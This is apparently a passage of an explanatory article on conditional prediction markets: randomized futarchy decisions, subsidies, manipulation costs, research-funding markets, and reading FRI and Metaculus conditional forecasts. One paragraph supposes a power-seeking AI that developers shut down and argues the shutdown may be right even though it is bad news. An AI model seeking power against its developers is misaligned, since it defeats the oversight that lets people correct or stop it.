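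The LessWrong post *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* goes further and proposes deciding at random only 0.1% of the time. (EDT is *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news. *Causal decision theory* recommends the one with the best effects. One reader thought these names unhelpful here, because the two theories agree on everyday choices and the two kinds of market don't.)

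If only 0.1% of decisions are made at random, the random decisions do almost no harm overall, but traders have almost no reason to bet on such an unlikely condition. The post proposes making the subsidy 1,000 times larger. Someone who wants to spend $10,000 on attracting good traders can offer $10 million, which they will lose only 0.1% of the time. An insurer could take on the risk for slightly more than $10,000. Alternatively, an organiser could open 1,000 markets, announce that all but one will be cancelled, and let traders use the same money in every one.

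Readers objected that traders would still have to lock up their stakes, and could earn more from government bonds, unless the organiser let them reuse the money. They added that traders would want extra compensation for the rarer payout.

Manipulation looks cheaper too. A contractor who would gain $1 million from being chosen could put $10 million into overpriced shares and expect to lose at most $10,000. The post's author replied that with subsidies and stakes a thousand times larger, other traders would have just as much to gain on average from correcting the price. This is right in theory, but only if those traders can raise the money and are willing to accept a very small chance of a very large win.

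Even with larger stakes, the scheme would give causal probabilities only for choices made by people who agree to randomize. Apple's rivals might like to know what would happen if Apple sued them, but they can't make Apple decide at random whether to sue.

Dynomight's most practical suggestion is for research funding. A funder would collect proposals for 100 large experiments and open a market on the result of each. It would then fund five at random, settle the bets on those, refund the rest, and use the prices in the refunded markets to choose ten more experiments. Choosing at random does little harm because every experiment on the list is one that somebody wants to run.

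### Uses that need causes and uses that don't

The forecast that misled the mayor would still serve the people living by the river well. If they see the spillway open, they should expect a flood with a probability of 20%, and they may want to move their cars. They don't need to know whether opening the spillway causes floods or is only a sign of one, because they aren't choosing whether to open it. Someone watching for a warning doesn't need to know the cause either, nor do two people trying to find out where they disagree.

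FRI's conditional trees are mostly suited to people who want to learn from an event, rather than those deciding whether to bring it about. FRI didn't require its indicator questions to be causes of extinction, because an answer can change someone's mind about the risk without being a cause of it. But readers can go wrong if they treat an indicator as something to prevent. The few traders in Manifold's version of FRI's questions thought extinction much more likely if developers shut down a power-seeking AI than if they didn't. That doesn't mean developers should leave such a system running. The shutdown is bad news because it means that somebody built a system that needed shutting down, but it may well be the right response.

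Rewarding people for avoiding an indicator would also make it a less reliable warning. If a company's managers knew that regulators counted every shutdown against the company, they might quietly restrict a dangerous system instead of shutting it down, and an absence of shutdowns would no longer be reassuring.

A few of FRI's questions were about policies, and the answers to these need more careful interpretation. The concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought the risk would be much lower if countries enforced a pause in AI research. But countries able to agree on a pause would probably also be better at managing AI in other ways, so a government can't assume that bringing about a pause would lower the risk by as much. The answers can still help show whether two people disagree about pauses, as long as someone then asks them to explain their answers.

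Whether a Metaculus pair gives the probability a reader needs depends on the parent question and the reader. An investor watching Bing's market share needs only P(A|B). An official deciding whether to ban TikTok needs P(A|do(B)), and a pair gives that only if nothing else affects both the ban and the outcome. Metaculus can't randomize events in the outside world. Asking forecasters directly for the effect of a policy wouldn't fix the problem either, because Metaculus would have no way to score the answers.

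Question writers can hold a suspected common cause constant by putting it in the condition, as in "if the operator opens the spillway and there is a storm". Anders_H pointed out that the number of questions grows very quickly as factors are added. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs its own pair of questions. Forecasters may also disagree about which factors matter. A reader replied that far fewer questions would be enough when most of the factors are unrelated to one another.

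Another option is to use conditions that are already nearly random. Hanson has proposed markets on the effects of electing a president that count only if the vote is extremely close, since chance then largely decides who wins. Dynomight likes the idea but notes that the closeness itself can have effects. If one candidate's supporters would riot after a narrow defeat, the market might make the other candidate look dangerous, even though a clear win for that candidate would do no harm. Most elections also aren't that close, so Metaculus would annul most such pairs without testing the forecasts.
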